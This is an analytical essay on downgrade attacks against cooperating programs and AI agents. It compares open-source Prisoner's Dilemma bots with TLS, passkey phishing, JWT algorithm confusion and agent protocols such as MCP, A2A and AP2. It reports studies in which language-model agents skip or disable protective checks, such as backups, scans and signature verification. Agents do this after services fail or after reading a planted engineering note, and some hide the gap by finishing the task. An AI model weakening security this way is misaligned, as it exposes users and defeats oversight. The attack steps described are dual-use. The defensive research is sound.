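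The simplest example is an agent that recognizes copies of itself. After its designer adds a recognizer, the new version no longer matches the old one, and copies of the old version defect against it. The designer might try to fix this by adding the old version's text to a list of accepted programs. But if the old version cooperates only with exact copies, this repeats the mistake of listing CliqueBot, because the new version will now cooperate with the old one, which will still defect.

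A sound recognizer can make M lose a partner without changing which programs M would accept. For example, M could be FairBot with an added recognizer that accepts when PA proves that a proof of the other program's cooperation exists. Since PA proves only true statements, that proof exists whenever the new recognizer accepts, and FairBot's original recognizer would have found it, so the addition seems harmless.

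PrudentBot nevertheless cooperates with FairBot and defects against the new agent. Whenever PA proves a statement, it can also prove that a proof exists, so the new agent cooperates exactly when the added recognizer accepts. The new agent therefore follows the same rule as the near-copy of FairBot that PrudentBot rejects in *is there only one fairbot*. Adding a sound but redundant recognizer has reduced both players' payoffs from 3 to 1.

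Ordinary complexity can have the same effect on agents with limited resources, such as DUPOC, which only searches for proofs up to a certain length. Each recognizer makes M longer, and a proof about M may have to cover several recognizers before it reaches the one that accepts. The proof could then exceed DUPOC's limit, and DUPOC would defect even though M is no less willing to cooperate.

Opponents can also respond to features of M that have nothing to do with how M treats them. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Adding a recognizer that accepts DefectBot could get TrollBot to cooperate with M, but M would lose a point to every DefectBot and lose PrudentBot's cooperation. Barasz and colleagues do not expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, so a designer has more reason to worry about PrudentBot and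 DUPOC, which defect against M for reasons their designers would defend.

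## Fallback after failure in AI agents

An exploiter does not have to pass a strong check if it can stop the check from finishing and the agent then falls back on a weaker one. Browsers had this weakness when they retried broken connections with SSL 3.0, so an attacker using POODLE could choose the version by breaking connections. Programs that read each other's code can have the same weakness, because every simulation or proof search has to stop at some point, even if it has no answer yet.

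### Timeouts in a program game

BudgetBot, from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, allows one second for its simulation.

```
BudgetBot(other):
    run other against BudgetBot for at most 1 second
    if the run finishes: copy its action
    else: defect
```

If the opponent always acts the same way on the same input, BudgetBot never cooperates with a defector. An opponent can make the simulation time out by doing something slow before it acts, but it gains nothing because BudgetBot then defects. The opponent gets 1 if it also defects and 0 if it cooperates, whereas it would have got 3 by cooperating quickly.

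Because of this strict rule, BudgetBot loses some partners. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another, none finishes in time, and both copies defect. The post points out that any agent with limited resources can fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses. A commenter suggested limiting computing steps instead of seconds, with each program passing part of its allowance to the simulations it starts. The program would still need a rule for what to do when the allowance ran out.

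A designer might try to win back the lost partners with a second test. Call the result FallbackBot:

```
FallbackBot(other):
    run other against FallbackBot for at most 1 second
    if the run finishes: copy its action
    else if R3(other): cooperate
    else: defect
```

Suppose R3 is the flawed recognizer from the previous section, which looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot. Impostor, which cooperates with FairBot and defects against everyone else, passes R3. It still cannot exploit FallbackBot, because the simulation finishes quickly and shows that Impostor defects. But Impostor's author only has to add a delay:

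```
SlowImpostor(other):
    if other == FairBot's source code: cooperate
    else: count to ten billion, then defect
```

The delay does not affect the proof about FairBot, so R3 accepts SlowImpostor. When the simulation times out, FallbackBot uses R3 instead and cooperates, and SlowImpostor eventually defects. If the game cuts SlowImpostor off before it finishes counting, the usual default action is also to defect. The table compares these agents with M, which cooperates if any of its recognizers accepts.

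| Agent | Payoff against Impostor | Payoff against SlowImpostor |
|---|---|---|
| M, which includes R3 | 0 | 0 |
| FallbackBot | 1 | 0 |
| BudgetBot | 1 | 1 |

FallbackBot is safer than M because it defects whenever the simulation shows a defection. But the opponent's author controls how long the simulation takes, and therefore whether FallbackBot ever uses R3.

Falling back is safe if the second test is sound. If R3 accepted only exact copies of FallbackBot, two copies would time out, accept each other and get 3 each, and no defector could pass. An attacker can downgrade an agent only if the agent accepts weaker evidence after a failure.

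### When a protective service fails

Agents built on language models face a similar choice when a safety check fails partway through a task. The studies below show whether agents stop or carry on without the check. None of the agents studied played a program game, in which they would have read an opponent's code and decided whether to cooperate with it, so their failure rates cannot show how often an agent like FallbackBot would lose.

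*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on twelve kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases. Each task required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. The 756 runs included some without faults, some with random faults, and some with faults aimed at the protective service.

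The assumed attacker could make a service fail for a while but could not change the agent's instructions or tools. Such an attacker might control another application that shares a request quota with the scanning service. By using up the quota, the attacker could block the scan while uploads still worked.

The researchers judged each run by the actual files, uploads and database queries, not by the agent's own account.

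| | No faults | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Runs that lost protection for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Runs that lost it after a fault | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |

The last row counts the downgrades. Targeted faults caused more downgrades than the other kind, partly because agents encountered targeted faults more often. The middle row also includes runs in which the agent skipped the protective step from the start, which happened in a third of the runs without faults. Attributing all the losses under targeted faults to the attack would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

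Of the 50 downgraded runs, 39 still completed the task. A user who checked only that the report arrived would not know that the agent never scanned it.

Downgrades under targeted faults were most common in database tasks (22.2%), followed by uploads (17.9%) and file operations (9.5%). The models also differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades after a fault, but only because it rarely used the protection. It worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs and never completed a task safely. Targeted faults raised Qwen Plus's overall rate of lost protection by 58.3 percentage points. Five of the seven models belong to series that first appeared in 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not apply to the newest models.

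In a second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues varied how often the service failed and what the agent learned about it. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection after a fault in 7 of 36 runs when they allowed one failure, 16 when they allowed two, and 20 when they allowed three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, losing protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs. Some agents become more likely to give up on a check that keeps failing, much as a browser fell back one protocol version after each failed connection.

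Clearer error messages did not stop agents from dropping the protection. Agents dropped it in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an outright failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown. In 68 runs, the agent continued with an unprotected operation even after a signature check had confirmed that the protection was missing. Every downgrade in this experiment came after the model had received notice of the failure and responded to it, so it could have stopped.

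### Keeping the requirement after a failure

Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, which separates the security requirements from the agent's plan. The software that hosts the agent stores the conditions for each sensitive action. An upload, for example, requires a valid scan and authorization for that exact file and destination. If the scanner fails, these conditions still apply, and the agent cannot remove them by switching to a different upload tool.

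The agent can still propose another way to meet the condition. ARGUS tests the proposal without touching the real data, then checks the conditions again just before each real action. The order of steps can matter. If an agent edits a file before copying it, the resulting "backup" does not preserve the original.

The researchers compared three setups in another 864 runs: no defense, a gate that only blocked unsafe actions, and the same gate with guidance on safe alternatives. There were 97 losses of protection in the runs without a defense and none in the 576 runs with the gate. Ma and colleagues note that a gate that controls every sensitive action should produce this result. In practice, an agent might have a tool the gate does not cover.

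The basic gate, which only blocks, left many tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the basic gate and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with the basic gate and 35 of 35 with guidance. The basic gate resembles BudgetBot, which is safe but misses chances to cooperate. Guidance is more like falling back to a second recognizer that is also sound, because the agent takes another route that meets the same requirement.

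A correct check can become outdated. In scripted tests where an authorization was changed or withdrawn after the system had checked it, the original version of ARGUS allowed all 112 operations that relied on the old authorization. A version that checked again at the last moment rejected all 112. This is less of a problem for a recognizer in a one-shot program game, where neither player can change its code after submitting it.

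### Acting on a reported failure

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a service actually failed, but Han found that an agent may weaken security merely because it reads about a compatibility problem in a document. Han had agents maintain server settings and gave them a note, written as ordinary engineering advice, that recommended against post-quantum key exchange for the time being. The model gpt-5.1 removed the post-quantum protection in 40 of 40 runs with this note and in none of 40 with a neutral document of similar length and style.

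| Model | Defense | With the note | With a neutral document |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 | None | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gpt-5.1 | Detector for malicious instructions | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gpt-5.1 | Prompt stating the security policy | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | Detector for malicious instructions | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The detector missed the note because nothing in it resembled an attack. The same model refused an openly hostile version of the request in all 20 runs. The policy prompt worked only for the dangers it named. It prevented the removal of post-quantum protection in 200 further runs that used five different approaches, but in 23 of 40 runs the agent broke a rule the prompt did not list, about how long to keep keys.

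Han also measured how often agents caused the same damage without an attacker. Given ordinary maintenance requests, gpt-5.1 removed the protection in 5 of 180 runs. In a separate study of web server settings, several models weakened the protection in 46 of 360 runs under neutral conditions. The rate may have been higher there because the requested change was closer to the security setting. Agents therefore make this mistake without an attacker, but much less often than gpt-5.1 did with the note.

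Claude-sonnet-5 did not show the same resistance in a second task, in which agents maintained a script that verified the signature on a software release before installing it. When a note described the verification step as unreliable, claude-sonnet-5 and gpt-5.1 each left the verification command in the script but made the script ignore its result in all 20 runs. In 18 of its 20 reports, claude-sonnet-5 mentioned the security consequence of the change.

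In one control, the script really was unreliable and the agent was asked to get it working. The agent kept the signature check in all 20 runs. In that test, a real failure did less harm than a note that gave the agent a reason to bypass the check. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, failures alone were often enough. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they do not show which result is more typical.

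A changed setting can also do more lasting damage than a forced retry, because it affects every later connection without further action by the attacker. An agent that maintained the code of a multi-scheme cooperator might similarly add a weak recognizer after reading that the strong ones rejected too many partners. Han's experiments do not test this, since no opponent read the resulting code and tried to exploit it. They also do not show that such changes are common in practice. Han searched 9,659 release-automation files that AI agents had edited and found 23 that mentioned a signature verifier. None of the 23 showed signs that verification had been removed or made optional.

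### Negotiation in agent communication protocols

Agents from different companies need common ways to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets one agent find another and give it tasks. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora let agents negotiate how they will communicate.

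Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) warn in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* of a downgrade attack on agents that negotiate a format under ANP. A hostile agent could cite compatibility to talk another into a less secure format, such as free text instead of structured data. They add that nobody has explored how to enforce a minimum level of security during such a negotiation. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists protocol downgrade among the threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Neither paper tests the attack.

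*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) considers how each protocol might let agents fall back to an older, vulnerable version.

| Protocol | What makes a return possible | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | No fixed versions or mandatory signatures | Flaws that developers have already fixed come back |
| A2A | Compatibility with older versions | Old errors return, but authentication limits the damage |
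| Agora | Agents may accept old protocol documents | Agents communicate insecurely |
| ANP | Agents need not enforce version hints | Negotiation becomes less reliable |

These judgments come from reading the designs, not from incidents. Anbiaee and colleagues ran one experiment, but it was about agents that called a tool from the wrong provider.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a more detailed scenario involving the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which agents can use to buy things.

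1. A shopper's agent looks for a merchant, and an attacker answers first with an unverified agent card, a file that describes an agent and how to reach it.
2. The card identifies the payment extension by an address that differs from the real one by a single character.
3. The shopper's agent compares the addresses loosely and accepts the card.
4. The attacker's endpoint supports only version 0.1 of AP2, so the purchase lacks the protection against replayed messages that version 0.2 added.

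The signature checks start only after this choice, so they all succeed. As with SSL 2.0, the attacker changes the version before the newer version's protections can take effect. An agent could prevent this attack by requiring an exact match with a stored address.

Tests have covered less than these predictions. *ProtocolBench* (2025) describes security probes of agents that answered medical questions, and reports that ANP can block most downgrade-style probes. A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) were more vulnerable than ANP and Agora to probes involving misconfigured TLS. The probes tested the connection's security, not whether an agent would accept a worse format.

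In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested an implementation of ACP and found serious flaws caused by optional message signatures. They assessed A2A from earlier publications, without testing it. Their results show that optional protection is dangerous, but they do not demonstrate a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two agents give up a protection that both would have used.

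In *A2ABreak*, the most thorough analysis of A2A's current text, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found no downgrade attack. They used language models to turn version 1.0.0 of the specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, searched it for attacks that were possible even when everyone followed the rules, and confirmed eleven flaws. But they assumed that every party had switched on all the optional protections, so their method excludes attacks that depend on a missing protection, which is where a downgrade seems most likely.

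A2A leaves room for such attacks. Anbiaee and colleagues described its agent cards as unsigned, though version 1.0.0 supports signatures without requiring them. The client authenticates by a method that the card lists, such as an API key or certificates on both sides. An attacker who could alter an unsigned card might therefore list only the weakest method, but would first have to get around the HTTPS connection that delivers the card.

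Signing the card would not prevent a peer from lying in it. One flaw that Lotfi and colleagues confirmed is that a signature identifies the card's publisher but does not show that the agent has the skills it advertises. A peer could likewise sign a card that lists only a weak option even though the peer supports better ones.

MCP has changed since most of these analyses appeared. In the November 2025 revision, the client and server still began with a handshake to agree on a version. Han notes that the July 2026 revision has no such negotiation and classes the old handshake as legacy. This removes an exchange that an attacker could tamper with. But a program that supports both designs has to choose between them, and if it tries the old one whenever the new one fails, it will repeat the mistake that browser makers spent years correcting.

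## Which TLS defenses work for cooperating programs

TLS designers built most of their downgrade defenses to protect two honest peers from a third party on the network. Cooperating programs can also face such an attacker if they exchange source code or lists of schemes over a network. But a dishonest peer, such as the author of Impostor, can exploit an agent without tampering with anything. The arguments for and against each defense rest on reasoning and small worked examples, as did the earlier analysis of M, the agent with three recognizers.

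### Authentication and preference order

Suppose two honest agents both support a proof of cooperation and a weak test that some defectors can pass. They send each other their code and a list of schemes, and use the strongest scheme on both lists. A third party deletes the proof from both lists, so the agents use the weak test.

This change alone does little harm, because two honest agents will cooperate under either scheme. In TLS, a weak mode lets the attacker read the data, but here the third party gains only if it also replaces one agent's code with a defector that passes the weak test and takes that agent's place in the deal. It could also delete both schemes from the lists, which would make the agents defect and lose two points each.

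Signatures prevent all of this if the agents already know each other's public keys. Each agent signs its code, the list it sent, the list it received and the choice, much as in the repaired SIGMA-N. A third party cannot change any of these without invalidating a signature. Since the lists arrive unchanged, both agents follow the order of preference and choose the proof.

A dishonest peer passes these checks without forging anything. It writes a program that defects, lists only the weak scheme, and signs the program and the list with its own key. The signature is valid, and the order of preference has no effect because the list has one entry. Bhargavan and colleagues' definition of downgrade security does not cover such a peer.

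A signature can still help after the game by showing who submitted the defecting program, so that others can refuse to deal with them. This deters exploiters only if getting a new identity takes money or effort. Outside a program game, nothing forces a player to run the code it shows, so a signature cannot prove that a player will run the program it signed.

### Refusing a weak scheme when the peer supports a stronger one

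The fallback signal in TLS makes a server refuse an old version when both sides support a newer one. M could apply a similar rule before using R3, its flawed recognizer:

```
if R1(other): cooperate
else if other's code supports R1's scheme: defect
else if R3(other): cooperate
else: defect
```

If the peer's code shows that it supports the stronger scheme, M does not fall back to R3. This helps against a third party that makes R1 time out, perhaps by using up computing time that it shares with M. But if the timeout had an innocent cause, two honest agents miss a chance to cooperate.

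A dishonest peer can defeat the rule by supporting only the weak scheme. Impostor contains one comparison and a default action and shows no sign of a stronger scheme, so M proceeds to R3 and cooperates. M cannot distinguish Impostor from an honest but outdated program by looking for missing features. A browser that pretended to support only old TLS versions would mostly weaken its own connection, whereas Impostor's author earns 4 points instead of 1.

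M would need evidence the peer cannot remove, such as M's own record of an earlier game in which the same peer used the stronger scheme. Websites often have such records of their users.

### Passkeys and weaker ways to log in

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The private key stays with the user, whose device logs in by using it to sign a random challenge from the website. The browser ties the signed response to the site's address, so a response given to a fake site will not work on the real one. Hardware security keys based on the same family of standards, FIDO, can do this as a second step after a password.

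Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, showed how to get around a hardware key without breaking it:

1. The victim enters a password on a fake login page, and the attacker enters it on the real site.
2. The real site asks for the security key. The fake page asks for it too, and discards the response.
3. The attacker asks the real site to use another method, such as a one-time code from the victim's phone.
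4. The fake page asks for that code as an apparent extra step, and the attacker uses it to log in.

Of the 100 most popular websites, 23 supported FIDO. All 23 let users choose a weaker method, and most required users to register one before they could add a security key. Ulqinaku and colleagues tested a fake Google login page on 51 people. The attack fooled 55% of them, and another 35% seemed likely to be vulnerable in practice.

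Passkeys have the same problem when a site keeps passwords as an alternative. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) describe an attack in which a fake site claims that the passkey has failed and asks for a password. They rate this attack as easy, whereas their attacks on the passkey system itself need malware on the victim's device or an attacker nearby. Proofpoint's *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* describes a similar downgrade, which the company's researchers had not yet seen in a real attack.

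This precedent fits M better than TLS does. The website accepts several login methods, and the person logging in picks one. The strong method still works, but the attacker avoids it. The real site receives an ordinary login, with no altered messages to detect.

Unlike M, the site has a record of which users have a security key. It could refuse weaker methods for those accounts, and an attacker could not erase the record by claiming to support only passwords. But users who lost their keys would also lose access. Google's Advanced Protection program accepts only security keys at login, but Ulqinaku and colleagues note that account recovery under such a rule is hard to offer to millions of people.

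### Tokens that name their own check

A JSON Web Token is a short set of claims, such as a user's name and permissions, that an application can check before granting access. Its header has an "alg" field, which names the algorithm that protects the token. Whoever presents the token can therefore try to choose how the application checks it.

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes two attacks that worked against some software libraries. In the simpler one, the attacker changes the token's algorithm field to "none", and the library accepts the token without checking any signature.

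The other attack changes the field from "RS256", which uses RSA signatures, to "HS256", which uses a MAC. The attacker writes a false token and computes its MAC using the issuer's public key, which anyone may have, as the secret. A faulty library uses the public key it would have used for RSA as the MAC secret and gets a matching code.

Under Sheffer and colleagues' rules, the application must decide which algorithms it permits for each issuer, and each key must work with exactly one algorithm. An agent could similarly assign one recognizer to each known developer before it reads any code. A developer assigned to R1 could then no longer exploit the agent by writing a program for R3.

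Authentication becomes useful against dishonest peers in this arrangement because the developer's identity determines which test the agent uses. But that test still has to be sound. A developer assigned to R3 could exploit the agent as easily as before. With strangers, the agent would have to use a sound recognizer or refuse to cooperate.

### Removing weak schemes and setting a minimum

If M's designer removes R3, neither a third party nor a dishonest peer can make M use it. M becomes unexploitable if its other recognizers are sound. M also loses R3's average gain of 2h − e, if that was positive.

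A minimum standard goes further by stating what evidence M requires and making M defect without it. The standard also covers recognizers that a designer or another AI agent adds later. Sheffer and colleagues give a good reason to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Some libraries banned the exact algorithm name "none" but ignored capitalization when they read the token, so attackers could write "noNE". A ban on Impostor's exact text would fail in the same way, because Impostor's author could add a space.

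The standard has to cover settings as well as names. Browsers that judged a cipher suite by its name alone overlooked short Diffie-Hellman primes. Suppose M's minimum is "a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q". If a peer cooperates with exactly that probability, the average payoffs are

peer: 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q
M: 3q

At q = 0.9 the peer gets 3.1 and M gets 2.7. Any minimum below 1 therefore lets a peer gain from occasional defection, even though the recognizer appears to prove cooperation.

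The minimum must also hold when something fails. ARGUS applied this principle to file and database tasks by keeping an agent's security conditions in force when a protective service stopped working. In a program game, if a recognizer timed out, M would defect unless another recognizer that met the minimum accepted the peer.

### Requiring two recognizers to accept

If M required two recognizers to accept, instead of any one, it would be unexploitable as long as one of the two was sound. The same reasoning supports hybrid key exchange, where an attacker has to break both methods.

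Requiring both recognizers to accept a peer keeps out more exploiters but also rejects more honest peers. Suppose an agent meets 800 honest peers and 200 exploiters. It has two recognizers, S and T, which each accept 90% of honest peers and 20% of exploiters, with independent errors. If the agent accepts a peer when either recognizer does ("or"), it rejects 8 honest peers (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%) and accepts 72 exploiters (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%). If it requires both to accept ("and"), it rejects 152 honest peers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%) and accepts 8 exploiters (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

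| Rule | Honest partners lost | Exploiters stopped | Average payoff | Average payoff if each exploit costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | 80 | 160 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| S or T | 8 | 128 | 2.51 | 1.86 |
| S and T | 152 | 192 | 2.29 | 2.22 |

The payoffs add two points for each honest partner gained and, in the fourth column, subtract one point for each successful exploit. With the ordinary payoffs, "or" does best. Switching from "or" to "and" stops 64 more exploiters but loses 144 more partners, worth 288 points. The switch is therefore better only if the agent loses more than 288/64 = 4.5 points per exploit, so "and" suits situations in which misplaced trust does much more harm than a missed deal.

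These figures assume that S and T make unrelated mistakes. Let c be the share of exploiters passing S that also pass T. Of the 40 exploiters that pass S, adding T stops 40(1 − c), but it also costs 72 honest partners, worth 144 points. If each exploit costs 10 points, T is worth requiring only when

400(1 − c) > 144, or c < 0.64

Let c be the share of exploiters fooling S that also fool T. If the errors of S and T are independent, c is 0.2 and adding T helps. If c is above 0.64, the agent does better with S alone. At c = 1, T stops no additional exploiters and still turns away 72 honest partners.

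A determined exploiter can often push c to 1. If S and T both examine how a program treats third parties, a program like Twin, which treats only its target differently, passes both, and adding more tests of this type would not help. A second recognizer is more useful for guarding against a mistake in a recognizer that experts believe to be sound, especially if the second uses a different method.

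An extra condition can also change how peers respond. TitForTatBot, from Duclaux and colleagues' program library, runs the other program against CooperateBot and copies its action. EBot first requires the other program to defect against DefectBot, then applies TitForTatBot's test, with one alternative for programs that fail it. In the machine-checked results for the eight main programs, only OBot exploits TitForTatBot. Both OBot and TitForTatBot exploit EBot, and DUPOC may too, depending on a proof length that nobody has settled.

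EBot's extra condition makes it defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot. TitForTatBot simulates EBot playing CooperateBot and defects because EBot does, while EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot. Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of programs an agent accepts, but some programs left in the set may stop cooperating with the agent. The guarantee holds only if at least one recognizer is sound for the combined agent.

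### Checking each scheme against the agent's actual code

A recognizer can meet that requirement by proving that the other program cooperates with the exact agent that is about to play. Proving that it cooperates with a similar agent is not enough, as Duclaux and colleagues' DupocTrollBot shows. DupocTrollBot defects against DUPOC but cooperates with the other eleven programs in their full library, including itself and CIMCIC. CIMCIC takes the same action as DUPOC against all eight of the main programs, so it looks like a fair substitute for DUPOC in a test, but that test would miss DupocTrollBot's defection against DUPOC.

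Web tokens have a similar weakness. An application that receives a valid token can present it to another application, which may accept it if both trust the same issuer. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require such a token to specify its intended audience, and each application to reject tokens meant for others. They also recommend a field that specifies the token's type wherever one type could be mistaken for another. A proof of cooperation should likewise identify M's full code, including every recognizer.

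This check works against dishonest peers, however they write their programs, as long as M and the peer each receive the other's real code. Signatures can stop a third party from substituting either program's code. Proofs get longer as M grows, which can make M reject honest peers if it limits proof length. Any update to M can also make old proofs useless.

### Limiting the stakes under weak schemes

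An agent that can vary the size of a deal can trust a peer partially. Suppose M divides each deal into ten equal parts and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma on each part for a tenth of the usual payoffs. It cooperates on all ten parts if a sound recognizer accepts the peer, but on only six if R3 alone accepts. An honest partner that only R3 accepts cooperates on the same six parts.

| Peer | Peer's payoff | M's payoff |
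|---|---|---|
| Partner accepted by a sound recognizer | 3 | 3 |
| Honest partner accepted only by R3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Exploiter accepted by R3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Peer that M rejects | 1 | 1 |

When M cooperates on six of the ten parts, the exploiter gets 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.8. A peer that could pass a sound recognizer would get 3, so it would lose by switching to an exploit. If M cooperated on seven parts, the exploiter would get 3.1, and such a peer would gain by switching. Six is therefore the largest number of parts on which M can safely cooperate with these payoffs.

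This addresses the greatest danger of a weak recognizer, which is that good partners may turn into exploiters. In the earlier example, adding R3 raised M's average from 2.20 to 2.35, but the average could then fall to 0. With the six-part limit, M starts at 2.29. Even if every peer outside the 60% that a sound recognizer accepts exploits R3, M still averages

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.96

The limit does not remove every motive to exploit. An honest partner that only R3 accepts gets 2.2 but could get 2.8 by defecting. Someone who only wants to harm M may also accept a lower payoff. In a single game with fixed payoffs, M cannot offer a smaller stake.

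Banks rely on similar limits for contactless cards, with mixed results. In *Cloning Credit Cards*, Roland and Langer (2013) used a downgrade to an older magnetic-stripe mode to make working copies of cards, but the copies were good for only a limited number of payments. In *First Contact*, researchers bypassed the limit on the amount and made single contactless payments of up to £100 in the United Kingdom. An agent would have to enforce its limits where the peer could not change them. It would also need a limit on total losses, because one exploiter could submit many copies of a program for small deals.

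### The price of strictness

The main objection to strict agents is that they may have no scheme in common and defect against each other. Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of all agents, and every agent cooperates only with exact copies of itself. An agent meets a copy in a quarter of its games and averages

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

All of them would get 3 if they could recognize one another.

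*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strict standard can quickly leave AI agents with nothing in common. The study tested whether two agents applied the same terms to the same events. The agents could use a term for important decisions only if the test showed, with 95% confidence, that they contradicted each other at most 5% of the time. They could still use other terms for low-stakes communication.

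In simulations with six terms, agents with unrelated meanings contradicted each other 40.7% of the time without the rule and 1.8% with it. But in 95 of 100 runs, no term passed the test. Even when the two agents' policies differed only by random noise, an average of only 3.8 of the six terms passed. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents answer the test honestly, so their method does not address a peer that behaves well during the test and differently afterwards.

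The objection has a good answer for cooperation schemes, because agents need compatible schemes, not identical ones. If the four developers instead used DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, with the settings in Oesterheld's theorem, every pair would cooperate and the average would rise from 1.5 to 3. None of these agents would need a weak recognizer to cooperate with the others. Agents that accept only exact copies would still not cooperate with any of them.

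Strict programs can also support cooperation in a mixed population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 random starting mixtures of their eight main programs, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in all of them. In 955 runs, it survived alongside the more lenient CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. When the researchers added DupocTrollBot and a similar program that targets CUPOD, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

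These results come from a small set of programs and depend partly on the unsettled question about proof length. With the opposite answer, 95.9% of populations of the eight programs reached full cooperation. Oesterheld's theorem also assumes unlimited proof searches. The reply is therefore strongest for short programs that are easy to analyze, and weaker for large neural networks.

A designer who wants more partners should first look for another sound scheme that is compatible with theirs. A weak scheme is worth considering only for honest partners that no sound scheme can reach, and only with limited stakes.

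| Defense | Against a third party between honest agents | Against a dishonest peer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the code, the schemes and the choice | Stops tampering | No protection during the game | Agents must know each other's keys |
| Preferring stronger schemes | Works if the lists are authentic | Fails if the peer lists only a weak scheme | Very little |
| Refusing a weak scheme when the peer supports a stronger one | Stops forced fallback | Fails if the peer supports only the weak scheme | Honest agents may defect after a real fault |
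| Assigning one recognizer to each developer | Works if identities are authentic | Stops the peer from choosing, but the assigned recognizer must be sound | Strangers need separate treatment |
| Removing weak schemes | Leaves no weak scheme to force | Works if the remaining recognizers are sound | Partners that only the weak schemes accept |
| Setting a minimum standard | Works if it also applies after failures | Works if it excludes every unsound recognizer | Partners that cannot meet it |
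| Requiring two recognizers to accept | Attacker must get past both | Works if one is sound for the whole agent, and fails if both share a flaw | More honest partners lost |
| Checking against the agent's actual code | Works if both sides receive the real code | Works | Longer proofs, and new ones after updates |
| Limiting the stakes | Reduces losses | Reduces losses and some of the motive to exploit | Smaller gains from honest partners |
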